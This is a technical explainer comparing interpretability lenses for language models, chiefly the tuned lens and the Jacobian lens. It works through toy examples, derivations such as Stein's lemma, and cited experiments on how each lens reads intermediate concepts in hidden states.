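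Other work keeps the translator and the loss but uses different text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the method to protein models, whose tokens are amino acids, and tunes a prediction head for each layer on part of UniRef50, a database of protein sequences. The readings suggest that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly adjust the confidence. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) uses a tuned lens to compare ways of adapting a prompt to a labeling task. From layer 20 on, the lens separated correct from incorrect labels better with a prompt rewritten by an automatic optimizer than with the original prompt. With *prompt tuning*, which adds trained vectors to the input, the advantage began at about layer 18.

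Sometimes the choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens makes little difference to the results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can help explain closed ones, relied on the logit lens and used the tuned lens as a check. It trained tuned lenses on yes/no questions about short passages, and on 100 held-out prompts their results looked much the same as the logit lens's. The check was rough, because it used a single random seed and covered only some of the layers.

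*LatentLens* (2026) applied the recipe to hidden states at image positions in models that combine a language model with an image encoder, with poor results. It trained the lenses on 2,000 images, or about 1.15 million image tokens. Averaged over layers, the share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing of language model and encoder and fell for the other three. This is probably because such models usually aren't trained to predict anything sensible at image positions, so the final distribution there may not be worth matching. The small amount of data, less than a fiftieth of the usual number of tokens, may also have contributed.

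### Translating a prediction or making one

The loss rewards any accurate prediction of the final output, even if the model has not yet computed that output at the layer being read. Suppose that two kinds of prompt produce the same hidden state at layer 10, but the model ends with 0.9 for "red" and 0.1 for "blue" on one kind, and the reverse on the other. If both kinds are equally common, the reading with the lowest average loss is 0.5 for each color. A lens that could learn any function would give, for each hidden state, the average of the final distributions that follow from it. This average predicts the model's final output, which may be quite different from what the model has computed by that layer.

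On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens could in this way output "red" for a state that doesn't yet hold "Mars", hiding the step a researcher might be looking for. Barez and colleagues raise this objection in their survey and cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

Defenders of the tuned lens can reply that an affine map is too weak to do much computing. It can only form weighted sums, while the layers it replaces contain nonlinear functions and attention. For some tasks, one can prove that this is a real limit. Suppose a prompt names either "big" or "small" and asks for either the same word or the opposite. The hidden state holds the word and the instruction as two separate features, but not the answer. Under an affine lens, the logit of "big" minus the logit of "small" has the form

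c + a (if the word is "big") + o (if the instruction is "opposite")

and the four correct answers require

- same, "big": c + a > 0
- opposite, "small": c + o > 0
- same, "small": c < 0
- opposite, "big": c + a + o < 0

Adding the first two lines gives 2c + a + o > 0, and adding the last two gives 2c + a + o < 0. No values of a, o and c satisfy both. Rescaling the vector doesn't change this, because it can't change the sign of the difference. If an affine lens gets all four right, the model must already have combined the word with the instruction.

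*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) runs into the same limit. It scores attention heads by how much their output favors the right answer, and one version of the score uses a tuned lens. If a head's output points toward the answer only after a later MLP block has transformed it, the head gets a low score even with the lens, because the translator can't reproduce what the MLP block does. This supports the defenders, but the lens can therefore miss useful information, and a low score doesn't show that a head contributes nothing.

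The reply is much less convincing for the Mars prompt, where a weighted sum is enough to produce the answer. Suppose "red" gets one point each for "fourth", "planet" and "color", and "blue" gets one each for "third", "planet" and "color". When the state holds "fourth", "planet" and "color", "red" beats "blue" by 3 to 2, even though nothing has computed "Mars". An affine map can look up many facts this way, as long as each answer has its own combination of clues.

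A trained translator will contain such a shortcut only if the association comes up often enough in the training text to be worth learning, since its 16.8 million parameters have to serve every kind of prompt. "The color of" often comes before a color word, but questions about the color of the fourth planet are rare, so the lens probably jumps ahead to colors in general more easily than to "red" in particular. The low penalties for moving a translator to a nearby layer don't rule out shortcuts, because "fourth" and "planet" may well remain in the residual stream for many layers, and a shortcut based on them would work at all of those layers.

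The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, but its readings at earlier layers can be more accurate than that output. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts with wrongly labeled examples, which mislead the models into giving wrong answers. The readings were most accurate at an early layer, and accuracy fell to chance by the last. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), the input came from a random process with known probabilities for the next token. A lens trained on the model's final distribution gave readings in the middle layers that were closer to the true probabilities than the model's own output was. Both results show that a lens trained on the final output can still pick up information from the middle layers, but they can't show whether the better answer was already there or the translator put it together from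 parts.

The same uncertainty affects individual readings. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* traces how a model arrives at "worst" after the phrase "the best of times". The relevant steps appear about six layers later with the logit lens than with the tuned lens. The tuned lens shows one MLP unit promoting "worst" as early as layer 3 and another promoting "opposite" at layer 5, but "worst" reaches first place only in layers 9 to 11. The reading "opposite" probably isn't just the translator's forecast of the next word, because the next word is different. The reading "worst" at layer 3 is more doubtful, since the model may have begun to prepare its answer there, or the translator may have learned that "worst" tends to follow "best of times". Testing this requires intervening on the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues did so for whole directions, with a method they call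 causal basis extraction.

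## Fitting each layer to its average effect on the output: the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is meant to show more than the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a reading should list the words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts. On the Mars prompt, the next word is "red". But if the hidden state at "is" contains the concept Mars, the model could name the planet if someone asked which one it had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues call concepts that the model could report in this way *verbalizable*.

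The Jacobian lens ranks "Mars" near the top for a hidden state if the state lies far along a direction in which a small push makes the model more likely, on average over a lot of text, to output "Mars". This can happen even if the model is about to output something else.

### Why the Jacobian is averaged

For each source layer ℓ, the lens uses the matrix

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

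Here t is the position of the source state and t′ is the position where the effect appears. The matrix takes the place of A in the general formula for a lens.

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and the way that prompt uses the concept. Suppose one prompt includes the instruction "answer no if the planet is Mars". On this prompt, a push toward Mars might raise the logit of "no" by 3 per unit and leave "Mars" unchanged, so a lens built from it would read the Mars direction as "no". If the same push raises "Mars" by 0.5 on 40 of 99 other prompts and has no effect on the rest, the average effect over all 100 is 0.2 on "Mars" and 0.03 on "no", and the averaged lens would read the direction mainly as "Mars". Averaging shrinks only effects that are rare or inconsistent. If a push toward Mars makes "planet" more likely in most texts, "planet"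 will appear in the reading too.

An average of matrices can also behave unlike any of the matrices being averaged. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees to the left or to the right preserves the length of every vector, but the average of the two rotations turns every vector into zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) raise this as a problem for the usual explanation of the lens, which relies on what a Jacobian means at a single point. In four open models, they compared how much the single-prompt Jacobians and the averaged matrix each stretch their main directions, and found that the averaged matrix was not typical of the individual ones.

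Their own account of what survives the averaging starts from an exact formula. For a direction v of length 1,

length of J v = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The factor a is the average size of the model's response to a push along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is the share of the response that remains after averaging over later positions in the same text, and ρ_c is the share that remains after averaging over texts. If a push produces the response (1, 0) in half of all texts and (0, 1) in the other half, the average response is (0.5, 0.5). Its length is about 0.71, so ρ_c is about 0.71. If the responses are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel and ρ_c is 0. Using a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that they could predict from the task which directions the lens would favor.

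So the lens can miss a concept that the model uses heavily if the concept's effect depends on the context. A direction that means "reverse the next answer" might push the output toward "small" in one text and toward "cold" in another, and little of this effect would remain after averaging. Gurnee and colleagues want averaging to suppress one-off uses such as "no" in the example above, but it also suppresses inconsistent effects that a researcher would like to see.

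### Computing the matrix

J has as many entries as a translator's matrix. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, is much more efficient than estimating them by nudging each number of the hidden state in turn and rerunning the model. One backward pass gives the derivative of a single output number with respect to every number in every earlier layer.

In the pseudocode from Gurnee and colleagues, the model processes a sequence of 128 tokens, and the program stores all the hidden states. The program then picks one of the d numbers in the final state, say the seventh, and sums it over all positions. A backward pass gives the derivative of this sum with respect to each hidden state. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a hidden state at position 50 can affect only positions 50 to 128, and the condition t′ ≥ t holds automatically.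 Averaging the derivatives over the source positions gives row 7 of each layer's matrix for this sequence. After d backward passes, all the rows are complete. The program repeats this for 1,000 sequences from text that resembles the model's pretraining data, and averages the 1,000 matrices for each layer.

The code sums over target positions, whereas the formula takes an average. *REVEAL* (2026), a paper that applies the lens to AI agents, also defines it with a sum, to match the official code. With sequences of equal length, the reading is the same either way, because the sum is a constant multiple of the average over all pairs of positions (64.5 times for 128 tokens) and normalization removes constant factors. Taking a separate average over targets for each source position would change the reading, because late positions have few targets and each of those targets would count for more.

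The Jacobian lens needs far less text than a tuned lens but not necessarily less computing. At d = 4,096, the full recipe takes about 4.1 million backward passes of 128 tokens each, or roughly 524 million tokens' worth. Training a tuned lens takes about 65 million tokens, and the model itself only runs forward. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a published lens for the large open model Inkling, took 18.6 hours to fit on two machines with eight H200 graphics processors each, even though it used only 250 prompts and computed 64 rows in each backward pass.

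A faster method runs backward passes from random combinations of the output numbers instead of from each number separately. If v is a vector of random signs, +1 or −1, a backward pass from the combination v gives the row vᵀJ, and multiplying v by this row gives a matrix that equals J on average. *jspace-lenses*, a set of lenses for two open models, uses 32 such combinations per prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has d = 3,584, this cuts the number of backward passes by a factor of 112. But the random signs add noise. Even with 1,000 prompts and fresh signs for each, the error would be at least a third of the size of J, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries.

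Gurnee and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with between 1 and 1,000 prompts and tested how well each version found known intermediate concepts. With as few as 10 prompts, it already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts brought only modest gains. Ten prompts need about 41,000 backward passes at d = 4,096, so fitting the lens takes less compute than training a tuned lens. It is plausible that so few prompts are enough, because a single sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, though these pairs are far from independent. The modest gains also suggest that the errors remaining at 1,000 prompts are mostly not sampling noise. Going from 10 to 1,000 independent prompts should cut random error in the matrix by a factor of ten, which should have improved the readings a lot if such error were the main problem.

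The choice of average matters little on Sonnet 4.5. Some prompts and positions have much larger Jacobians than others and could dominate the mean, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried the median of each matrix entry, with similar results. Leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, or positions followed by punctuation, didn't help noticeably either.

On other models such details can matter more. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, leaving out the first 32 positions instead of none improved the typical rank of the target tokens in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still about 100 times worse than the logit lens. Errors in the code are also hard to notice. *J-lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers. One of them used the hidden state entering each layer instead of the one leaving it, and the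 resulting matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, so the difference could be mistaken for noise. The last position of a sequence also has to be left out, because its only target is itself, so its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix and pulls the average toward the logit lens.

### Lens vectors and the J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector of one token. Ignoring normalization, the token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with the hidden state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact score for models that rescale by the root mean square. The direction that determines a token's rank also includes the learned factors of the normalization, which Gurnee and colleagues leave out of their definition of lens vectors.

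Lens vectors can be much more alike than the words they stand for. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and J multiplies the first by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. If the unembedding has the perpendicular rows (0.7, 0.7) for "Mars" and (0.7, −0.7) for "tea", the lens vectors are (7, 0.7) and (7, −0.7), with a cosine of 0.98. Almost any state that scores high on one will score high on the other. Ostrow and colleagues describe the general case, in which a token's lens vector is a mixture of J's input directions, each weighted by how strongly J stretches it and how well the result matches the token's unembedding row.

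A ranked list can therefore contain several words for one thing in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues instead look for a few lens vectors that add up to something close to the state. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, the lens vectors might be (1, 0) for "Mars", (0, 1) for "red" and (0.6, 0.8) for "planet". For the state (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so all three words score high. But the state is 5 times the "planet" vector, so a decomposition into as few vectors as possible returns only "planet".

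They therefore define the *J-space* as the set of all sums of at most k lens vectors with no negative coefficients. They usually choose k no larger than 25, because they found that only about that many lens vectors were meaningfully active at one time. The limit is essential because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. Without a limit on k, and with negative coefficients allowed, the J-space would usually be the whole space. In the two-number case with k = 1, the J-space consists of three half-lines starting at the origin. The state (3, 4) lies on one of them. The state (−2, 0) isn't near any of them, and its closest point in the J-space is the origin.

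In a real model, a hidden state's *J-space component* is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is what the lens vectors can't capture with k tokens. Finding the nearest point exactly would require trying every set of k tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with gradient pursuit, which builds the set step by step. They found that the J-space component accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance of hidden states at any layer.

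The 10 percent figure measures how much of the hidden state is in the format the lens reads. It doesn't measure how much of the model's computation uses that format, so the lens doesn't necessarily miss 90 percent of what matters. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions an averaged Jacobian picks out can explain any share of the hidden state's variance. An entry of the hidden state could vary a lot from token to token without affecting the later layers, and it would then add a lot of variance but contribute nothing to J. Later layers could also respond strongly to a direction that hardly varies.

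Gurnee and colleagues also propose a way to compare two candidate J-spaces, such as ones built from different target layers or with vocabularies of different sizes. They measure the distance from each hidden state to the nearest point in each J-space. If the two distances are nearly equal for every state the model actually produces, the J-spaces count as close, even if they share no vectors. However, two J-spaces could approximate the model's states equally well and still attach different words to the same state, so close J-spaces may not give similar readings.

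### Why a derivative can read differently from a regression

A regression and a derivative both replace the remaining layers with a linear map, but defenders of the Jacobian lens argue that they estimate different things. A regression, like the tuned lens, predicts where a hidden state usually leads, so its result for a Mars state can include "red". A derivative measures the effect of adding a very small amount of Mars to whatever is already in the hidden state. In their view, this is too little to trigger the further steps a model takes when it is actually processing the concept of Mars, such as recalling the planet's color, so the derivative captures the more direct route from representing the concept to outputting its name.

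A toy model makes the argument precise. Let the hidden state be (m, r), where m is the amount of Mars and r the amount of red. Each is 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The later layers turn this state into

(0.5m, r + f(m))

where the first number is the final logit for "Mars" and the second the logit for "red". The function f stands for the step of recalling the color. It rises from 0 at m = 0 to 1 at m = 1, but it is flat near both ends, like a switch: a little Mars has no effect, and once there is enough, a little more or less makes no difference. One such function is f(m) = 3m² − 2m³.

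In the state (1, 0), the model has worked out Mars but not yet red. The true output is (0.5, 1), so the model will say "red". The logit lens returns the state unchanged. The outputs for all four states are (0, 0), (0.5, 1), (0, 1) and (0.5, 2), and a regression fits them perfectly with the rule (0.5m, r + m). The function f contributes nothing to the derivative, because its slope is zero at both m = 0 and m = 1, so the average Jacobian has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1).

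| Map | Result for the state (1, 0) | Top word |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (logit lens) | (1, 0) | "Mars" |
| Regression | (0.5, 1) | "red" |
| Average derivative | (0.5, 0) | "Mars" |

The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence rather than squared error, but it would also give "red" in this example, because the rule (0.5m, r + m) reproduces the final distribution exactly.

The derivative gets "Mars" to the top by missing a real effect. Removing Mars from the state entirely, by changing m from 1 to 0, lowers the logit of "red" from 1 to 0, and the regression measures the size of this effect correctly. Both methods therefore measure causal effects here, so the derivative's advantage does not come from the regression being only correlational. The derivative is accurate for small changes and suits a researcher who wants to know what the state contains, while the regression is accurate for large changes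 and suits one who wants to know what would happen without Mars.

If we change the toy model slightly, the regression does pick up a mere correlation. Suppose the later layers compute (0.5m, r + a), where a is 0 or 1 and comes from another position in the text through attention. The layers never use m to produce "red", but a happens to equal m in 90 percent of the training text. The best prediction for the second logit is then r + 0.1 + 0.8m. For the state (1, 0), the regression gives (0.5, 0.9) and ranks "red" first, although removing Mars from this state would not change the logit for "red". The derivative gives (0.5, 0). The labels "correlational" and "causal" from Gurnee and colleagues fit cases like this one.

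How well the argument carries over to real models depends on whether their later layers act like switches and on where their hidden states lie. If f were a straight line, f(m) = m, its slope would be 1 everywhere, and the average Jacobian would give "red" as the top word, as the regression does. If f is still switch-like but m takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, the average slope of f is its total rise divided by the length of the range, which is 1. The average Jacobian then gives (0.5, 1) for the state (1, 0), and the top word is again "red". The result changes because the average is taken over a different collection of states, even though the later layers and the state being read are the same.

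### Jacobians for a single relation

The idea of replacing later layers with an average Jacobian is older than the Jacobian lens. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) used it for one relation at a time in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. For "plays the instrument", they looked for an affine map from the hidden state at "Miles Davis", partway through the model, to the final state that produces "trumpet". They took eight examples of a relation and, for each, computed the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the subject's hidden state, with the other seven examples in the prompt as demonstrations. The map's matrix W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and its bias b is the average of F(s) − W s, where F(s) is the model's actual final state for the subject state s.

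They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For almost half, the map gave the same first token as the full model on more than 60 percent of new subjects. It did much worse on others, such as the CEO of a company, which suggests that the model retrieves these facts less linearly. The Jacobian map also agreed with the model more often than a linear regression on the same eight examples. This comparison somewhat favors the Jacobian map, because the regression has to fit thousands of coefficients for each output number from only eight points, while each Jacobian contains millions of derivatives. With plenty of data, the regression might have done as well.

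These maps go from a subject to the answer, which the Jacobian lens should avoid. One of the relations links things to their colors, such as banana to yellow, and a similar map for planets would turn "Mars" into "red". Averaged derivatives can therefore still skip ahead to the answer if all the prompts in the average require the same step. This suggests that the Jacobian lens shows "Mars" largely because it averages over unrelated text, most of which doesn't involve naming a color.

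The switch argument also has some support. Hernandez and colleagues found that their Jacobians underestimated how much the final state changes from one subject to another, so they had to multiply W by a constant greater than 1. Flat ends like those of f would cause this underestimate, but so could normalization, which they point out prevents changes in a vector's size from passing through the model in the ordinary way.

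The Jacobian lens has no bias term. Hernandez and colleagues found that maps with only the bias, or with neither the matrix nor the bias, agreed with the model much less often, and concluded that a good map needs both. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) later found that the average Jacobian alone did nearly as well for some relations, such as those between forms of the same word.

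### When the two coincide

Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, gives a condition under which the average derivative and the regression slope are exactly equal. If a single number x follows a normal distribution, then for any reasonably smooth function g,

average of g′(x) = Cov(g(x), x) / Var(x)

The right-hand side is the slope of the regression line. If g(x) = x³ and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the derivative, 3x², averages 3. The covariance of x³ and x is the average of x⁴, which is also 3. If x is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are unchanged, but the two sides are no longer equal. The derivative is 3 at both points, while the regression line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1.

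*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) applies the lemma to the Jacobian lens by treating the average of the present and future final states as a function f of the hidden state h. If h has a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, the average Jacobian of f equals the matrix of the best least-squares linear prediction of f(h) from h, Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹. Under this assumption, the Jacobian lens is a regression computed in a different way.

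The proof also shows what happens when h is not Gaussian. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to the probability density p, so that in one dimension

average of f′(x) = −average of f(x) × (log p)′(x)

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², (log p)′ is the straight line −(x − μ)/σ², and the right-hand side becomes the regression slope. For any other distribution, (log p)′ is this line plus a remainder r(x), and

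regression slope − average derivative = average of (f(x) − mean of f) × r(x)

The gap is zero if the distribution is normal or f is linear. It can be large when f is curved and the distribution is far from normal. The toy model with its switch is an extreme case because m takes only the values 0 and 1.

Yan and colleagues count a second source of error besides this gap, which is that even the best linear map can't reproduce a curved function. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, both errors shrank as the source layer moved closer to the target. They suggest that this is why the lens gives poor readings in early layers, where many nonlinear steps lie ahead (the R-lens is a later attempt to improve those readings). But they measure error against the best linear prediction of the output, and a Jacobian lens that matched this prediction perfectly would give "red" in the toy model. The gap they treat as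 a bias is the reason "Mars" comes out on top. A large gap in early layers shows that the two kinds of lens disagree there, but it isn't enough to show that the Jacobian lens is the one that fails.

Ostrow and colleagues object that the hidden states of transformers are known to be far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The two enormous entries in Pythia 12B are an example. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics of Yan and colleagues, who also derive the formula for the non-Gaussian case, but it casts doubt on whether the average Jacobian of a real model is close to a regression.

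Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence on this point, because they used the lemma to design another lens. The Jacobian lens has no vector for a word of several tokens, such as "photosynthesis". For some 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word. They averaged the model's hidden states at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for all other words and multiplied the result by the inverse of the covariance matrix. By Stein's lemma, this vector should point in roughly the same direction as a Jacobian lens vector for the word would, although it is computed only from statistics of hidden states. The new lens found "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens found only "phot". But it sometimes gave the final answer already in early layers, as the tuned lens does. One would expect this if the derivative and the regression differ in Claude.

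The lemma also assumes that the output depends only on h. In a transformer it also depends on the other positions, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and their contents are usually correlated with h. The version of the toy model with the extra input a shows that the two maps can then differ even when every distribution is Gaussian. Suppose m and a follow normal distributions with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The regression slope from m to "red" is 0.8, because m predicts a well, but the average derivative is 0, because the later layers never use m to produce "red".

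## Which layer and which positions the lens is aimed at

In the toy model, the regression read "red" in a state that held only Mars, partly because it was aimed at the final layer. Suppose the later layers work in two steps. They first turn (m, r) into (0.5m, r), and then add f(m), the recalled color, to the second number. A regression aimed at the final layer predicts the result of both steps, so for the state (1, 0) it gives (0.5, 1) and reads "red". A regression aimed at the layer between the two steps predicts only the result of the first, so for the same state it gives (0.5, 0) and reads "Mars", as the average derivative does.

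If a tuned lens shows "red" on a real model and a Jacobian lens shows "Mars", the reason could be that they have different targets, rather than that one uses regression and the other uses derivatives. Published comparisons rarely separate these two explanations, because nearly all lenses aim at the end of the model. Within that, some aim at the final output distribution, some at the final hidden state and some at the hidden state one layer earlier. Some also aim at later tokens.

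### Matching hidden states instead of distributions

The tuned lens matches the model's final distribution. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, matched hidden states instead, a difference that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also highlights. For a source layer ℓ and any later layer k, they looked for the matrix A that minimizes

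sum over examples of ‖A h_ℓ − h_k‖²

This is ordinary linear regression without a constant term, and it takes much less computing than training a tuned lens by gradient descent.

The two targets can give different words even at the same layer. Suppose a hidden state leads half the time to final logits of 6 for "red", 0 for "blue" and 4 for "brown", and the other half to 0, 6 and 4. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 3, 3 and 4, which puts "brown" first. The prediction with the lowest KL divergence averages the two distributions instead, and gives "red" and "blue" 0.44 each and "brown" only 0.12. A regression on hidden states can therefore favor a word that is always the model's second choice. (This example ignores normalization.)

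Yom Din and colleagues used the 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, which predicts masked words instead of the next word. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through each model, recorded the hidden states at one random position per sentence, and used regression to fit a matrix for every pair of layers. GPT-2 had 1,176 matrices, counting the embedding as layer 0. On 3,000 other sentences, they measured how much of the target layer's variance each matrix explained. The matrices explained more of the variance than the unchanged hidden state did throughout both models. In BERT, the unchanged state completely failed to predict the target layer for most pairs.

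When the regressions were aimed at the final layer, their top token matched the model's own 28 to 45 percent of the time in GPT-2's early layers. Up to layer 44, their match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. Regression matrices fitted on Wikipedia also worked on news articles, and vice versa, though GPT-2's agreement fell by 5.5 to 8 percent.

For BERT, they also checked by hand whether the top five tokens at every layer were grammatically plausible in 50 sentences. They found that 85.4 percent of the regression's tokens were, compared with 52.8 percent of the logit lens's. This is weaker evidence about the layers than it may seem, because a map fitted to final states will tend to produce the kind of words BERT usually outputs, whatever the early layer has computed.

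*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) makes such maps smaller by passing the state through a bottleneck 1 percent as wide. For GPT-2's 1,600 numbers, the bottleneck would have 16, and the map would have 51,200 parameters instead of 2.56 million. The bottleneck makes the choice of target more important. In a full matrix, each entry of the target state has its own row, so an entry that varies a lot doesn't affect how well the regression predicts the others. In the simplest version of the bottleneck, all entries are predicted from the same 16 numbers, and minimizing squared error favors the entries that vary most, even if the unembedding hardly uses them. The tuned lens doesn't have this problem because its loss compares the distributions computed after the unembedding.

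### Leaving out the last layer

Researchers have mostly aimed the Jacobian lens at either the last layer or the one before it. The main formula and the pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* use the last layer, but an appendix gives the second-to-last layer as the default for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the paper. Reproducing the lens from the main formula alone will therefore give a slightly different one.

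Gurnee and colleagues tried both targets and found that including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings. They suggest that the last layer specializes in calibrating the next-token prediction and holds less meaning. When they tested how well different versions found known intermediate concepts, aiming at the second-to-last layer and averaging with the ordinary mean helped slightly. They describe the versions as fairly consistent overall, so the choice of target probably doesn't explain much of the Jacobian lens's performance on this model.

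The chain rule shows what changes. The last layer adds an update to the state it receives. Let D be the derivative of that update, and let K be the Jacobian from the source layer to the second-to-last layer on a given prompt. If we ignore effects between positions, the Jacobian to the final layer is (I + D)K, where I is the identity matrix. Its average is

average of K + average of DK

A lens aimed at the second-to-last layer keeps only the first term. Suppose that, for some hidden state, this term gives "Mars" a score of 3 and a comma a score of 2. If the second term adds 2 to the comma's score, a lens aimed at the final layer ranks the comma first, by 4 to 3. That ranking is useful for predicting punctuation but not for detecting that the hidden state represents Mars.

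The drawback of the earlier target is that training fits the unembedding to the final hidden state, but the lens applies it to a different layer. A lens aimed at layer k in effect moves the hidden state to layer k and then reads it with the logit lens, so it has the logit lens's problems at that layer. The sharp drift at Pythia 12B's final layer suggests that even one layer could matter. On Sonnet 4.5, this probably matters little. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the last few layers, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses have nearly parallel vectors for the same token and agree on the top token, so the coordinates there must already be close to those of the output.

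nostalgebraist's attempted fix for GPT-Neo from 2021 does the opposite, since it runs the model's last layer on the hidden state before decoding. In an update to *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist wrote that this variant "dramatically helps" with some models.

Running the last layer helps with one model, while leaving it out helps with another. A likely reason is that the last layer both moves the state into the unembedding's coordinates and adjusts the probabilities of likely next tokens. Skipping it makes the readings worse if much of the move into those coordinates happens there. If the coordinates already match one layer earlier, as they seem to in Sonnet 4.5, skipping the last layer mainly removes the adjustments. The best target for Claude may therefore be a poor one for another model.

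The variant also has its own problem, because the last layer was trained on states from the layer just below it, not on states from halfway through the model. The last layer also contains attention, so its output depends on the states at earlier positions as well as on the one being read. Unlike the other lenses, the variant is therefore not a fixed map from one hidden state to a list of words.

### Aiming at the middle of the model

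*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines the lens for any source layer and any target layer, so the target can be much earlier. This can be useful. In the toy model, a target before the color recall keeps "red" out of the reading. But the farther the target is from the end, the less likely the unembedding is to decode it. If the logit lens shows only word fragments at layer 20, even a perfect map from layer 10 to layer 20 will give fragments.

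Adding a second map from layer 20 to the final layer to solve this, and multiplying the two average Jacobians, would not generally give back the ordinary Jacobian lens, because the chain rule does not hold for averages. It does hold on a single prompt, where the Jacobian of the whole stretch is the product of the Jacobians of its two parts (or, with several positions, a sum of such products over the positions in between).

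For example, let the hidden state be a single number x that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The layers up to the middle cube it and the remaining layers take the cube root, so the final state is x again. The first part has derivative 3x² at x, and the second has derivative 1/(3x²) at x³. Their product is 1 for every x, so the average Jacobian of the whole is 1. But the two derivatives average 7.5 and about 0.21, and the product of those averages is about 1.56.

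| Map | Source to middle | Middle to final | Product of the two | Direct map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average derivative | 7.5 | 0.21 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Regression | 3.4 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1 |

The product is too large here because a steep slope in the first part always occurs with a shallow slope in the second, and averaging the parts separately loses this connection. The product can also be too small. If both parts have a slope of 2 in half of all texts and 0 in the rest, the average over the whole stretch is 2, but each part's average is 1, so their product is only 1. A real model could behave like this if it uses a concept at every stage for some kinds of text and at no stage for others.

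Regressions don't combine exactly either, as the table's second row shows. On the text used for fitting, two regressions in a row can never have a lower squared error than a direct one, because their product is a single matrix and direct regression finds the matrix with the lowest squared error.

Yom Din and colleagues replaced some stretches of layers in a 24-layer GPT-2 with regressions and ran the others normally, for instance by alternating a few real layers with a jump over the next few. Some of these combinations matched the model's top token more often than a direct jump to the final layer did. The real layers can evidently still use states that a regression has mapped to a middle layer. The team chose which stretches to replace by multiplying the shares of variance that the regressions explained, which worked well for the first half of the layers but not for the second.

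That experiment measured only the final prediction. No published test seems to measure how well a lens aimed at the middle of a model finds intermediate concepts. Such a test would fit a regression and an average Jacobian from the same source layer to several target layers, apply the unembedding to each result, and count how often "Mars" appears among the top-ranked tokens. On Sonnet 4.5, targets at about 60 to 90 percent of the model's depth would make sense because the logit lens already finds some intermediate concepts there. Anthropic's published code lets users set the target layer, so the Jacobian half of the test would be easy to run.

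If regressions found as many intermediate concepts as Jacobians when both targeted the layer at 70 percent depth, most of the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead would come from its usual target. If regressions still found far fewer, the Jacobian lens's use of derivatives would better explain the difference. However, no single target would suit every prompt. A model may recall the color of Mars early but need many more layers for an obscure fact, so the same target could come after the last step on one prompt and before it on another.

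### Effects on the present token and on later ones

The target position matters for similar reasons. In "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a model may work out "Mars" as soon as it has read "Sun", although the next word is "is". Mars influences the output only later, after attention has moved it to another position. A lens that measures only a state's effect on the prediction at its own position would therefore pick up "is" and could miss "Mars".

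The default Jacobian lens averages over the current position and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues also tried using only the current position and using only later ones. They consider the current-only version conceptually closer to the logit lens, while the later-only version isolates what a hidden state makes available to the rest of the text.

In a sequence of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, about 1.6 percent, pair a position with itself. Those pairs can still dominate the average if their Jacobians are large enough. Suppose a push toward Mars raises "Mars" by 1 at its own position and by 0.01 at each later one. A source position has 63.5 later positions on average, so together they would contribute about 0.64, or 39 percent of the total.

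Yan and colleagues measured these effects in Qwen3-8B by taking the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, and this concentration increased in later layers. Many of the largest effects were a position's effects on itself, especially in later layers. The others clustered around certain positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

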